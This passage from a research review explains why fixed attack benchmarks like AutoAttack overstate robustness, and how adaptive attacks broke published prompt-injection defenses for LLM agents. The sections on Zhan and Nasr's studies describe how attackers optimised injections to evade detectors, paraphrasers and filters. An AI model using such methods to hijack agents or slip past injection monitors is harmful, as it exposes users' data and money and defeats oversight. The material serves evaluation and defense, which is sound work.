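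But when AutoAttack can't break an image, it returns the image unaltered. The original classifier resisted on more than half of the images, so most of those that Kang and co-workers transferred were unaltered. Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer on 1,000 images, using Auto-PGD to push each one as far towards misclassification as it could. The combination's accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's images and 52.2% on the new ones, slightly below the original classifier's 53.9%. AutoAttack's score is meant for judging the classifier under attack, and its images are a poor test of any other.

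### The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that needs no adversarial training. It copies the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, and collects predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions so that no single layer or class dominates. They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the best known, and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

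Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense from its public code. AutoAttack gave 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then built an attack on the CIFAR-10 version in steps:

- Ordinary PGD with 500 rounds left 54.0%, already better than AutoAttack.
- Computing the altered pictures on a copy that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, and then showing them to the real defense, left 32.6%.
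- Averaging the gradient over many draws of the random noise left 27.5%.
- More rounds, more averaging and a different loss function left 11.3%.

Combining this with a second attack based on Auto-PGD brought the figure to 10.9%, and to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from only 100 test pictures, but a 50-point gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample. The defense violated the assumption that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, and CrossMax also hid the useful gradient.

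A general check devised by Zimmermann and colleagues would have exposed the problem without being tailored to the defense. Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then ran the original evaluation on the modified classifier. A sound attack should succeed every time, but this one succeeded on only 60% of the pictures. Because the check tests the attack rather than the defense, a fixed ensemble could include it.

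The first version of the re-evaluation had a serious bug. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected report. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program. A tailored attack is new code that few people have examined, whereas many people had run AutoAttack, whose core papers had about 2,500 citations by the end of 2023.

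### A front end that masked gradients

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small noise-removing network in front of an already trained classifier. They trained only the added network, on images attacked with PGD, using very small updates and at most one pass through the data. The combined model kept its accuracy on unattacked images, but gradient attacks almost stopped working. It was fully differentiable and included a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow, so nothing in the architecture suggested that gradients would be useless.

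The front end barely changes a picture, so an attacker can compute the altered picture using only the classifier behind it, then submit that picture to the whole system. The table compares this attack with AutoAttack's components on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The classifiers had already been adversarially trained at three strengths. A "random trio" is three such systems, with one picked at random to answer each time.

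| System | Training strength | Unaltered pictures | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Attack that ignores the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random trio | 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Random trio | 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
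| Random trio | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The single systems matter because they seem to satisfy all three of RobustBench's entry rules, yet the full AutoAttack overestimated their robust accuracy by 17 to 26 points. They would have triggered RobustBench's warning flag, since Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 21 points after the gradient attacks, far more than the flag's threshold.

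The random trio defeats Square Attack too, because the attack uses the scores to test whether each change helped, and here the scores also move when a different system answers. Its score of 90.8% is about 17 points above the leader of today's RobustBench ranking. RobustBench would not accept a randomized classifier, but anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on one, as Boytsov and colleagues did. The software then prints an easily missed warning suggesting its version for randomized classifiers. That version omits Square Attack, so a user who follows the advice loses the component that triggers the flag.

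AutoAttack failed when gradient masking and randomness occurred together, and each disabled the part of AutoAttack that would have compensated for the other. Randomness alone did not cause the failure. Boytsov and colleagues also built random trios from three robust classifiers of different designs, with no front ends. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of these trios to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average of their members under PGD.

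### Overfitting, selection or accident

The RobustBench team feared "overadaptation" to AutoAttack, but a defense can get an inflated score in several ways. Developers may adjust it, knowingly or not, until AutoAttack fails. Researchers may try many ideas and publish the ones with high scores, which favours ideas whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. Or a design chosen for other reasons may contain a feature that AutoAttack can't handle.

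There is little evidence that defenses were fitted to AutoAttack in particular. The published defenses behind the ten large gaps in Yao and colleagues' comparison date from 2020 or earlier, so most of their developers could not have tuned against AutoAttack. There is better evidence that defenses were fitted to gradient attacks in general. Xiao and co-workers did this deliberately, while Boytsov and colleagues did it unintentionally, because training against PGD rewards any change that makes PGD fail, including one that spoils the gradient. Such defenses can also mislead AutoAttack, since three of its four components use gradients.

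Selection is harder to study because nobody publishes a count of abandoned designs. But if researchers were selecting for AutoAttack's mistakes, the top of the leaderboard should contain many classifiers whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. Yao and colleagues included five leading RobustBench entries in their comparison, and Adaptive AutoAttack lowered none of their scores by more than 0.08 points. This is reassuring about the leaderboard in 2021, but it is weaker evidence about defenses outside the entry rules, where a high AutoAttack score can still draw attention to a weak defense.

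Most of the documented failures look like accidents. Adding noise, refusing doubtful pictures and cleaning up the input are old ideas with their own rationale, and Zhang and colleagues note that "ensemble everything everywhere" mostly combined approaches that had failed before. Outsiders can't rule out deliberate tuning, though, because they see only the finished defense. A test's maintainers can deal with accidents by adding a rule, a warning or another component, as RobustBench did, but developers who were tuning against the test would adjust to each addition.

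### Where AutoAttack stayed accurate

AutoAttack's record is very good for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. Its figures ranged from 57.14% to 62.80% on the five leaderboard entries, and it was slightly stronger than the tailored search on one of them. The agreement between AutoAttack and the search is not fully independent evidence, because the attacks that the search found for these models were all variations of Auto-PGD. Yao and colleagues also cite another automated search, Composite Adversarial Attacks, that improved on AutoAttack by up to one point on such models. An error of that size could swap neighbouring defenses in the ranking but would not make a weak defense look strong.

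One reason for this accuracy is that the classifiers are alike. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that adversarial training has dozens of variants whose differences matter for training but not to an attacker. An attack that works on one variant will very likely work on the others. The best RobustBench entries in 2021 were all variants of this method, so a fixed attack had to handle only one kind of serious defense. Its worst errors came on defenses that worked in other ways, which are the ones a researcher with a new idea most needs to know about.

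### Automating the tailoring

Adaptive AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that runs the same search on every defense, but it produces an attack specific to each one. The search draws on three collections of parts. The first contains eight attack algorithms with ranges for their settings. The second contains ways to make a copy of the defended classifier easier to attack, by removing a layer or by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The third contains loss functions.

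The tool first uses Auto-PGD to find the most useful altered copy. It then tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss function on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of pictures and repeats until it has a winner. It sets aside the pictures that the winner broke and searches again for an attack on the rest, normally stopping after three attacks. Altered pictures count only if they fool the real defense. (*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, from 2022, describes a different method with almost the same name, which aims to be faster than AutoAttack.)

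Yao and colleagues compared the results with attacks that people had designed for three of the defenses:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Best attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| Xiao with adversarial training, limit 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Hu | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

Yao and colleagues removed the algorithm that people had used against the Xiao defense from their tool's collection, to see whether the tool could find another way to break it. It did, though the result was slightly weaker. On the Stutz defense the tool beat the human attack, but only with eight attacks in sequence. With the usual three it reached 39.54%. These results count against the strong form of Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate defense-specific attacks. Yao and colleagues claim only to have automated part of the work. Their tool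 recombines known techniques, and people still have to invent new ones and add them. For example, the blend that broke the Hu defense was not in the collection.

Language models could go further, since they can read a defense's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure this. Starting from more than 600,000 papers, they found 211 suitable defenses with public code and got the code running for 46 of them, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images and must return altered versions within the perturbation limit. It breaks the defense if accuracy on the altered images falls below half its original level.

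General-purpose coding agents broke none of the 75 defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that runs the defense, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step gradient attack, and then extends that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples but only 6 of the 51 real implementations (about 12%, though they report 13%). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 of the teaching examples and 11 of the real implementations (about 21%).

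Many of the failures were unrelated to the defenses' robustness. No model broke any of the 16 implementations that used an old version of TensorFlow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of all 51 implementations running in the required form. It made 22 differentiable, and the one-step attack worked on 13. It never worked out how to fix masked gradients. In early 2025, then, agents could do the routine part of an expert's work but failed on the kind of defense that also misled AutoAttack.

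Scores rose quickly. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at ICML later in 2025 reports a success rate of 30% for Claude Opus 4 on the real implementations, and 37% for the strongest combination of agents. Models have become much better at long coding tasks since then, so current ones would probably do better. In *Claudini*, a 2026 study of attacks on language models, coding agents received a library of more than 30 published methods and a fixed computing budget. They found new attack algorithms that outperformed the existing ones, including on prompt injection.

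## Which conditions behind AutoAttack hold for agents

Croce and Hein could keep AutoAttack's settings fixed because image classifiers have much in common even when their defenses differ. AutoAttack's design depends on at least five shared conditions, and most of its large errors came on defenses that violated one of them. A tool-using agent comes close to meeting only one of the five.

| Condition | What AutoAttack uses it for | Tool-using agent |
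|---|---|---|
| Inputs vary continuously and gradients are usable | Three of the four attacks follow gradients | Text has no small steps, and many agents hide their gradients |
| There is an agreed limit on the change | ε sets the first step size and defines the score | No natural limit |
| One success test fits every model | The same loss functions work for all classifiers | Nearly met, if a program can check the attacker's goal |
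| The same input gives the same answer | One query shows whether a change helped | Rarely |
| Queries are cheap | Thousands of queries per picture | Every attempt is a full run of the agent |

### Searching without gradients or a limit

An attacker can raise a colour value by 1/255, but there are no intermediate values between one word and another. The best-known workaround, GCG, uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token (a word or piece of a word) and then tests them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a 20-token string. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly.

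Weak attacks make a defense's score hard to interpret. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that gradient attacks could generally break an undefended image classifier completely. Automated attacks on language models typically succeed well under 100% of the time even without a defense, so a low attack success rate on a defended model may have little to do with the defense.

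Prompt injection has no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that image researchers needed this limit because the right label depends on the picture. An attacker who swaps a cat for a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing. Limiting attackers to small changes keeps the right label the same. Injections don't need such a limit, because no wording on a web page makes it right for an agent to send the user's money to a stranger. An attack can therefore use any text, and Rando and colleagues conclude that a standardized "toy" problem for injection is inherently difficult to create.

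But ε also set a limit on the attacker's power. Testers of agents would have to limit it in other ways, such as by specifying which documents the attacker can write in, how long the text can be and how many tries the attacker gets. These limits would be conventions, as ε = 8/255 was for images. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could have defined similar toy problems for language models, for example by limiting attacks to a fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to.

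Without ε, testers also lose a useful check on their own work. An image attack with no limit should always succeed, so a failure reveals a fault in the attack. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, where even unlimited attacks currently need considerable manual effort to succeed. As a partial substitute, *AutoPI* gave the agent the attacker's goal openly, as if the user had asked for it, and counted how often the agent completed the task at least once in 50 runs. This gives a rough ceiling for the ASR, since an agent that can't do something on request probably won't do it when tricked, but it doesn't show whether the search for injections works.

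### Success that a program can check

Much of the security research on language models concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer forbids. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" content has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. These judges make mistakes, and a defense whose output filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks the judge misses.

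Injection tests can avoid most of this when ordinary code checks the outcome, as in AgentDojo. Rando and colleagues agree that an injection's goal is often clear and that testers can measure success directly, although their summary table still lists "defining success" among the area's difficulties. Their main complaint is that the check needs a realistic workplace with working tools, and adding tasks to one takes a lot of work.

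Not every goal is this simple. In IPI Arena, a benchmark from a public competition, each case has up to four criteria and counts as broken only if the agent meets all of them. One is often that the agent hides the harmful action from the user, and a language model judges whether it did. Scoring programs can also have loopholes, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited one.

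### Changing answers and expensive runs

Most commercial models offer no way to guarantee the same answer to a repeated prompt, according to Schwinn and colleagues, and some of the software that runs open models adds randomness too. Providers also update their models without announcing it, so two teams testing the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

For randomized classifiers, Croce and Hein have Square Attack accept a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. They cut the number of changes it tries from 5,000 to 1,000 to save time, but the attack still takes 20,000 passes per image instead of 5,000. On an agent, every pass would be a complete task with several tool calls.

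Randomness also affects what counts as a broken case. Suppose an attacker tries 100 different injections on each case, and each one works 2% of the time. At least one will succeed in about 87% of cases. If the tester replays each successful injection five times, about 10% of them will work again at least once. Both figures are correct, so a standard would have to specify which one to report.

In the *AutoPI* experiments, one configuration made up to 529 attempts per case, for a total of 305,400 runs of a mid-sized open model on AgentDojo and about 96 GPU-hours. *AutoPI* cut the test from 949 cases to 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, and left out the strongest models because of the cost.

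Schwinn and colleagues expected such costs to deter outsiders from re-testing published defenses the way Tramèr and colleagues had re-tested defenses for image classifiers. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues re-attacked twelve language-model defenses the same year. But Nasr's team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and few academic groups have comparable resources.

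### Is computer security the better model?

Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues independently argue that security problems for language models are harder to define and evaluate than the earlier image problems. Both groups still recommend something close to a fixed test. Rando and colleagues want research aimed at scientific understanding to focus on narrow, formal sub-problems, as image research did with ε. Schwinn and colleagues want public leaderboards, shared evaluation software and access to fixed model versions for guaranteed periods. They also want new defenses tested against a broad, well-documented set of attacks, not only the latest one.

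Schwinn and colleagues also suggest practice targets for attack algorithms, such as a model trained to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a particular hidden text. The tester knows that a successful input exists, so if the algorithm doesn't find one, the algorithm is at fault. Testers could use targets like this to check a frozen injection ensemble.

Narrow tests can make a system look safer than it is. Image defenses that did well within an ε limit failed against simple color changes. Most leading chatbots answered forbidden requests rephrased in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

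Nasr and colleagues object to the comparison with image classifiers itself. They write that in computer security, algorithms alone rarely find the best attacks, except in simple searches such as guessing passwords. Image classifiers were unusual because PGD, an algorithm that needs little compute, beat any human attacker. Researchers expected the same for language models, but their automated attacks were slow and needed a lot of compute, and expert humans routinely did better. They conclude that testing defenses for language models is more like computer security, where experts often write attacks by hand for one particular defense. They consider surviving an automated test necessary but not sufficient, and warn developers not to treat it as a target.

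A fixed ensemble could still serve as a minimum test. Computer security has standard automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of generated input to see whether it crashes. Engineers find many bugs this way, but they don't assume a program is secure because it didn't crash.

### A frozen search needs only a success signal

A fixed procedure may not need the conditions that are missing for agents. *AutoPI* connects to a benchmark through two functions. One lists the cases, and the other plants an injection, runs the agent once, and returns the transcript and whether the attack succeeded. AutoPI needs no gradients, no scores from the target and no ε. Its developers first used it on AgentDojo and then on IPI Arena without changing the search.

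Nasr and colleagues also did not need a new kind of algorithm for each defense. Their automated attacks all follow one loop, in which the attacker generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to produce better ones. They used human judgment to choose which attack to run on each defense. An ensemble could avoid that choice by running all the automated attacks, though this would take more compute.

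But a yes-or-no signal contains little information. If an agent resists the first few hundred injections, the search gets no indication of which ones came close, much like PGD when the gradient is zero. None of the four attackers in the *AutoPI* comparison broke more than 6.2% of the Haiku 5.5 cases. Attackers therefore look for richer feedback. In *AutoPI*, a second language model reads the transcript of a failed attempt and picks a reason from a fixed list, for example that the agent treated the injection as data. When a defense uses a separate detector, the search can also use the detector's confidence score, as Nasr and colleagues did.

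### The settings an ensemble would freeze

| Setting | What has to be fixed | Choice in *AutoPI* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Which harmful actions to attempt | The benchmark's own goals |
| Placement | Which emails, pages or files hold the injection | The places the benchmark provides |
| Starting texts | Where the search begins | The benchmark's built-in injection, a catalogue of 132 ways to write one, or both |
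| Attacker model | Which model writes the injections, with what prompts | Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, for every target |
| Feedback | What the attacker learns from each attempt | Success or failure, and the transcript without hidden reasoning |
| Attempt budget | Number of tries, and when to stop | At most 133, 529 or 601, depending on the strategy, stopping at the first success |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows in advance | The user's request, but not the defense |

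Croce and Hein used the same settings on every image dataset they tried. Injection settings may not transfer as well. Against Qwen3.6-35B, AgentDojo's built-in injection succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo's own cases but in none of the 41 IPI Arena cases.

The budget also depends on whether one counts computing or attempts. The model behind PIMiner, a rival attacker, writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt, so ten PIMiner attempts can use more computing than a hundred by *AutoPI*. *AutoPI* therefore gave every attacker the same amount of computing instead of the same number of attempts. That is fair to the people paying for the test, but a real attacker may care more about the number of attempts, because each failure risks detection.

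Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker. When Nasr and colleagues told their search how a defense called MELON worked, the search's attack success rate rose from 76% to 95%. An ensemble could include this step by giving its attacker model a description of each defense before it starts. The procedure would still be fixed, but its attacks would be specific to each defense, much like those of Adaptive AutoAttack. The results would then depend partly on how honestly and clearly the developer described the defense.

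### The attacker model gets old

AutoAttack has no equivalent of the language model that writes injections. Auto-PGD computes its attack from the target's own gradients by simple arithmetic, so the 2020 version is no weaker six years later. An attacker model relies on what it learned in training, and agents keep improving after that training ends.

*AutoPI* uses the same attacker model for all targets so that differences in ASR reflect the targets. The model is open, so others can repeat the work without depending on a company, but an open model can still become outdated as an attacker. If agents scored much better in 2028 against an attacker model from 2026, they might be more secure, or the attacker might have fallen behind. Climbing the Hill, another attacker in the comparison, was trained against a series of increasingly robust models, for example, and *AutoPI* notes that a still more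 robust target may require another round of training.

Replacing the attacker model makes old and new scores incomparable unless somebody re-tests the old agents. RobustBench can re-test old classifiers because it requires submitters to share the trained models, but a company may have withdrawn its agent. Maintainers could instead publish the ensemble in numbered editions and run both the old and the new edition on the agents that are still available. The difference between the two scores would roughly measure how much the attacker had improved.

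### Partial coverage can only flatter a defense

Any ensemble will leave out some ways of building an injection. *AutoPI* takes its catalogue from PIAtlas, which sorts injections into six classes by how the text works on the model. For example, structural spoofing imitates a trusted source such as a system message, obfuscation disguises the instruction, social engineering invents a reason to comply, and output coercion dictates the form of the answer. The paper states the effect of omitting a class as an inequality. Let C be the set of all classes and S the classes that a test includes. Let R_c(f) be the share of cases in which agent f resists a best-effort attacker who may use only class c. Then

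min_{c∈S} R_c(f) ≥ min_{c∈C} R_c(f).

Adding classes to the test, like adding attacks to an ensemble, can never raise the measured robustness. That figure equals the agent's worst-case robustness only if the test includes the agent's weakest class.

Here is an invented example with two agents, 100 cases numbered 1 to 100, and only four classes:

| Class | Cases broken, agent X | Resisted by X | Cases broken, agent Y | Resisted by Y |
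|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 1–40 | 60% | 1–55 | 45% |
| Social engineering | 31–50 | 80% | 1–20 | 80% |
| Obfuscation | 1–10 | 90% | 1–10 | 90% |
| Output coercion | 36–95 | 40% | 1–30 | 70% |

Without output coercion, X's minimum is 60% and Y's is 45%, so X looks better. With all four classes, X's minimum falls to 40% while Y's stays at 45%. Counting case by case, as AutoAttack does, makes the reversal much larger. After the three-class test, X has 50 unbroken cases and Y has 45, but after the full test X has 5 and Y still has 45. Incomplete coverage can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order, which is a serious problem for a test meant mainly for comparison.

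Such gaps occur in practice. The *AutoPI* paper cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general search in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario. When the attacker could use only one kind of structural spoofing, the model resisted in 36%, so the general search had evidently not fully exploited that technique. The paper also reports that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes.

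However, the inequality assumes a best-effort attacker in every class, and for a fixed number of attempts, broader coverage leaves fewer for each. *AutoPI* broke fewer AgentDojo cases by dividing 529 attempts among 132 techniques, about four each, than by using the same number to refine one strong starting text. A broad test with few attempts can therefore overstate robustness more than a narrow one. No one has a complete list of classes either, so the inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size.

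### Defenses that rewording cannot test

Some defenses restrict what the agent may do without changing the model. Suppose the chat agent that summarizes Bob's article can send messages only to people the user named. If an injection persuades it to message anyone else, ordinary code blocks the message, so a search over wordings will always fail, and the resulting ASR of 0% will be correct for that goal.

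But the page's owner could still ask the agent to add a bad link to the summary for Alice, whom the user did name. The rule allows that message, so the outcome again depends on the model. A test will find this weakness only if adding such a link is one of its goals. Testing such a defense therefore means looking for harmful actions that the rules permit, or for mistakes in the rules. *AutoPI* similarly argues that rewriting planted text cannot test CaMeL, which resists such text by design because it plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone.

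They also replayed successful injections, once each and unchanged, against three other defenses that control the agent from outside the model. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. These figures are lower bounds because the search was not adapted to those defenses.

An injection leaderboard would need entry rules, as RobustBench does, but they would have to be different:

- Defenses that restrict actions would go on a separate list. Their developers would publish the restrictions, and the test would include harmful goals that the restrictions allow.
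- Every entry would report its success on ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. The three defenses in the replay lowered this figure by 18 to 32 points.
- Random behaviour could not disqualify an entry, or hardly any agent would qualify. The rules would fix the number of repeated runs instead.
- The agent would have to stay available in an unchanged version for a stated period, so that others could repeat the test.

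Ranking restricted agents on a separate list would keep a buyer from using the leaderboard to decide whether to train the model or restrict the agent. RobustBench mostly avoids this problem because the defenses it excludes usually add little robustness, whereas restricting an agent's actions may be real protection, possibly the most reliable kind available. Leaving restricted agents out entirely would limit the ranking to defenses that attackers can defeat with the right wording. Ranking them with the others would put them near the top merely because they happened to forbid the actions the test's attacks aimed for.

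## Studies that re-attacked published injection defenses

Most published injection defenses try to make the model ignore planted text, or to detect the text before the model acts on it, without changing the agent's permissions. Their developers usually tested them by replaying known injections, and many reported an ASR near zero. Several research groups have since attacked these defenses harder, as Tramèr and colleagues did with thirteen defenses outside the language-model field, and most of the injection defenses failed. A fixed ensemble could have found the weaknesses if one search, rerun on every defense, was enough, but it would have missed them if each defense failed only to an attack designed for it.

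### Altering one attack for eight defenses

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that shows the agent a tool result containing the attacker's instruction. In half of the cases, the attacker wants the agent to take a single harmful action, such as making a payment, and in the other half, to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker.

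Their starting point was GCG, the gradient method for text, with full access to the model's weights. It adds a short string S next to the attacker's instruction and adjusts S to minimize

L_attack = −log P(target | prompt containing the instruction and S),

where the target is the opening of a reply that calls the attacker's tool. They then altered the method wherever a defense would have stopped it:

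| Defense | What it does | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | A small classifier screens each tool result | Added a second goal, that the classifier should call the text harmless, and alternated between the two goals |
| Language-model detector | A model answers yes or no to whether the text contains an injection | Added the same kind of second goal and optimized both at once |
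| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable, such as GCG's gibberish | Replaced GCG with AutoDAN, which builds the string from left to right so that it reads as normal text |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords the tool result before the agent sees it | Optimized two strings, one to hijack the agent and one to make the paraphraser reproduce the first |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | Tells the agent to ignore commands in tool results | None |
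| Delimiters | Put marks around each tool result | None |
| Repeated user request | Restates the real task after each tool result | None |
| Fine-tuning on failed attacks | Trains the model to ignore injections | None |

For the language-model detector, the combined loss was αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect with α = 0.5. L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to answer "no".

Every attack succeeded in more than 50% of cases, using one optimized injection per case. InjecAgent's ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% against the undefended Llama agent. Fine-tuning lowered the Vicuna rate to 12%. The fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the ordinary injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

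Zhan and colleagues used defense-specific attacks on only the first four defenses in the table. They broke the other four with plain GCG, using the same settings across defenses for each model. A fixed GCG attack would therefore have broken half of the defenses.

The attacks had unusually favourable conditions, though. GCG needs the model's weights, which attackers of commercial agents don't have, and the models were weak even for 2025. In 16 AgentDojo cases, the attack succeeded nine times with no defense, seven times against the written warning and five times against the language-model detector. Zhan and colleagues suspect that AgentDojo's texts, which are nearly four times as long on average, make the attack string harder to optimize.

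### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues re-attacked twelve defenses, ten against injection and two against jailbreaks. The loop behind all of their attacks has four steps: propose candidate texts, score them against the defended system, select the best, and update whatever writes the next batch. The four families of attack differ in how they carry out these steps:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose which tokens to replace. The team used GCG on only one defense, RPO, which adds an optimized text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks.
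- Reinforcement learning trains the attacker. A language model without safety training writes a candidate, sees the response and its score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on a case, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards what scored well.
- Search keeps the attacker's weights fixed and stores its past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of them and writes eight new versions, and a second model rates each result from 1 to 10. The store keeps the best attempt for each combination of length and diversity, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.
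- Human attackers do all four steps themselves. More than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose an attack for each defense by judgment, but the choice followed the benchmark. They used the search and the contest against all eight defenses that they tested on AgentDojo, and reinforcement learning against the other four, adding GCG for RPO. So nearly all the automated attacks on tool-using agents came from one search algorithm, and the team reports using it without tuning its settings. The feedback to the algorithm varied by defense, and included the detector's verdict and score when the defense used a detector.

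The reinforcement-learning attacks were more tailored. The two jailbreak defenses shared a scoring formula, but each injection defense had its own, and the attacker model was given the method section of each defense's paper. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an injection if the model fails. Against this defense, the attacker's candidates all scored badly at first. Midway through training, the attacker found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a full bypass. A test with half the budget would probably have rated the defense as secure.

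### Results on the injection defenses

The AgentDojo tests used 80 cases from three of the four suites. The search made up to 800 attempts per case, and the static attack made one. A case counted as broken if any attempt achieved the attacker's goal.

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that the static attack's ASR was as low as 1% against these defenses and the search raised it above 95%. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attack, and the search reached 96%.

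The other defenses in the AgentDojo tests check for injections with separate software. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google filter. MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. These are the results for all the separate defenses with two commercial models:

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
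|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 89% of cases against every defense except PIGuard, where it succeeded in 71%. However, with PIGuard the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defense.

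The static attack had a 0% attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the undefended one. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model. Anyone relying on the static attack would have concluded that the model was immune and that none of the defenses made a difference.

The team also counted how many attempts the search needed before its first success. Among the cases it broke, the median was 13 for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so a frozen version could probably use far fewer than 800 attempts with little loss. The team suspects that several independent runs per case would help more than longer runs, because results vary a lot between runs.

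### Which figures can be compared

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each defense's original evaluation and so counted different things as success. Against StruQ, a defense that trains the model to keep instructions and data apart, the attacker only had to make the model produce a fixed phrase instead of an answer, and succeeded every time. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model perform a different task, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, and did so with over 80% accuracy. Neither figure can be compared directly with a success rate for stealing files in AgentDojo.

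The same kind of attack on the same defense can give very different results on two benchmarks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jia and co-workers in which an optimized attack on SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, succeeded in 88% of cases on one benchmark and 46% on the other.

The AgentDojo results above come closer to a fair comparison, because the cases, the algorithm and the maximum budget were the same. They are effectively a small trial of a fixed procedure, but they would still make a poor ranking:

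- The search received a confidence score from some defenses and not from others.
- The team dropped some of the attacker's goals for Protect AI, because the detector deletes the secrets that the attacker was supposed to steal.
- The MELON figures seem to come from a search that knew how MELON works, since its result for Llama 3.3 70B matches the one the team reports for an informed attacker.
- With 80 cases, chance alone can move a figure near 50% by about 11 points in either direction. GPT-5 Mini's higher ASR with Protect AI than with no defense may be partly an accident of this kind.

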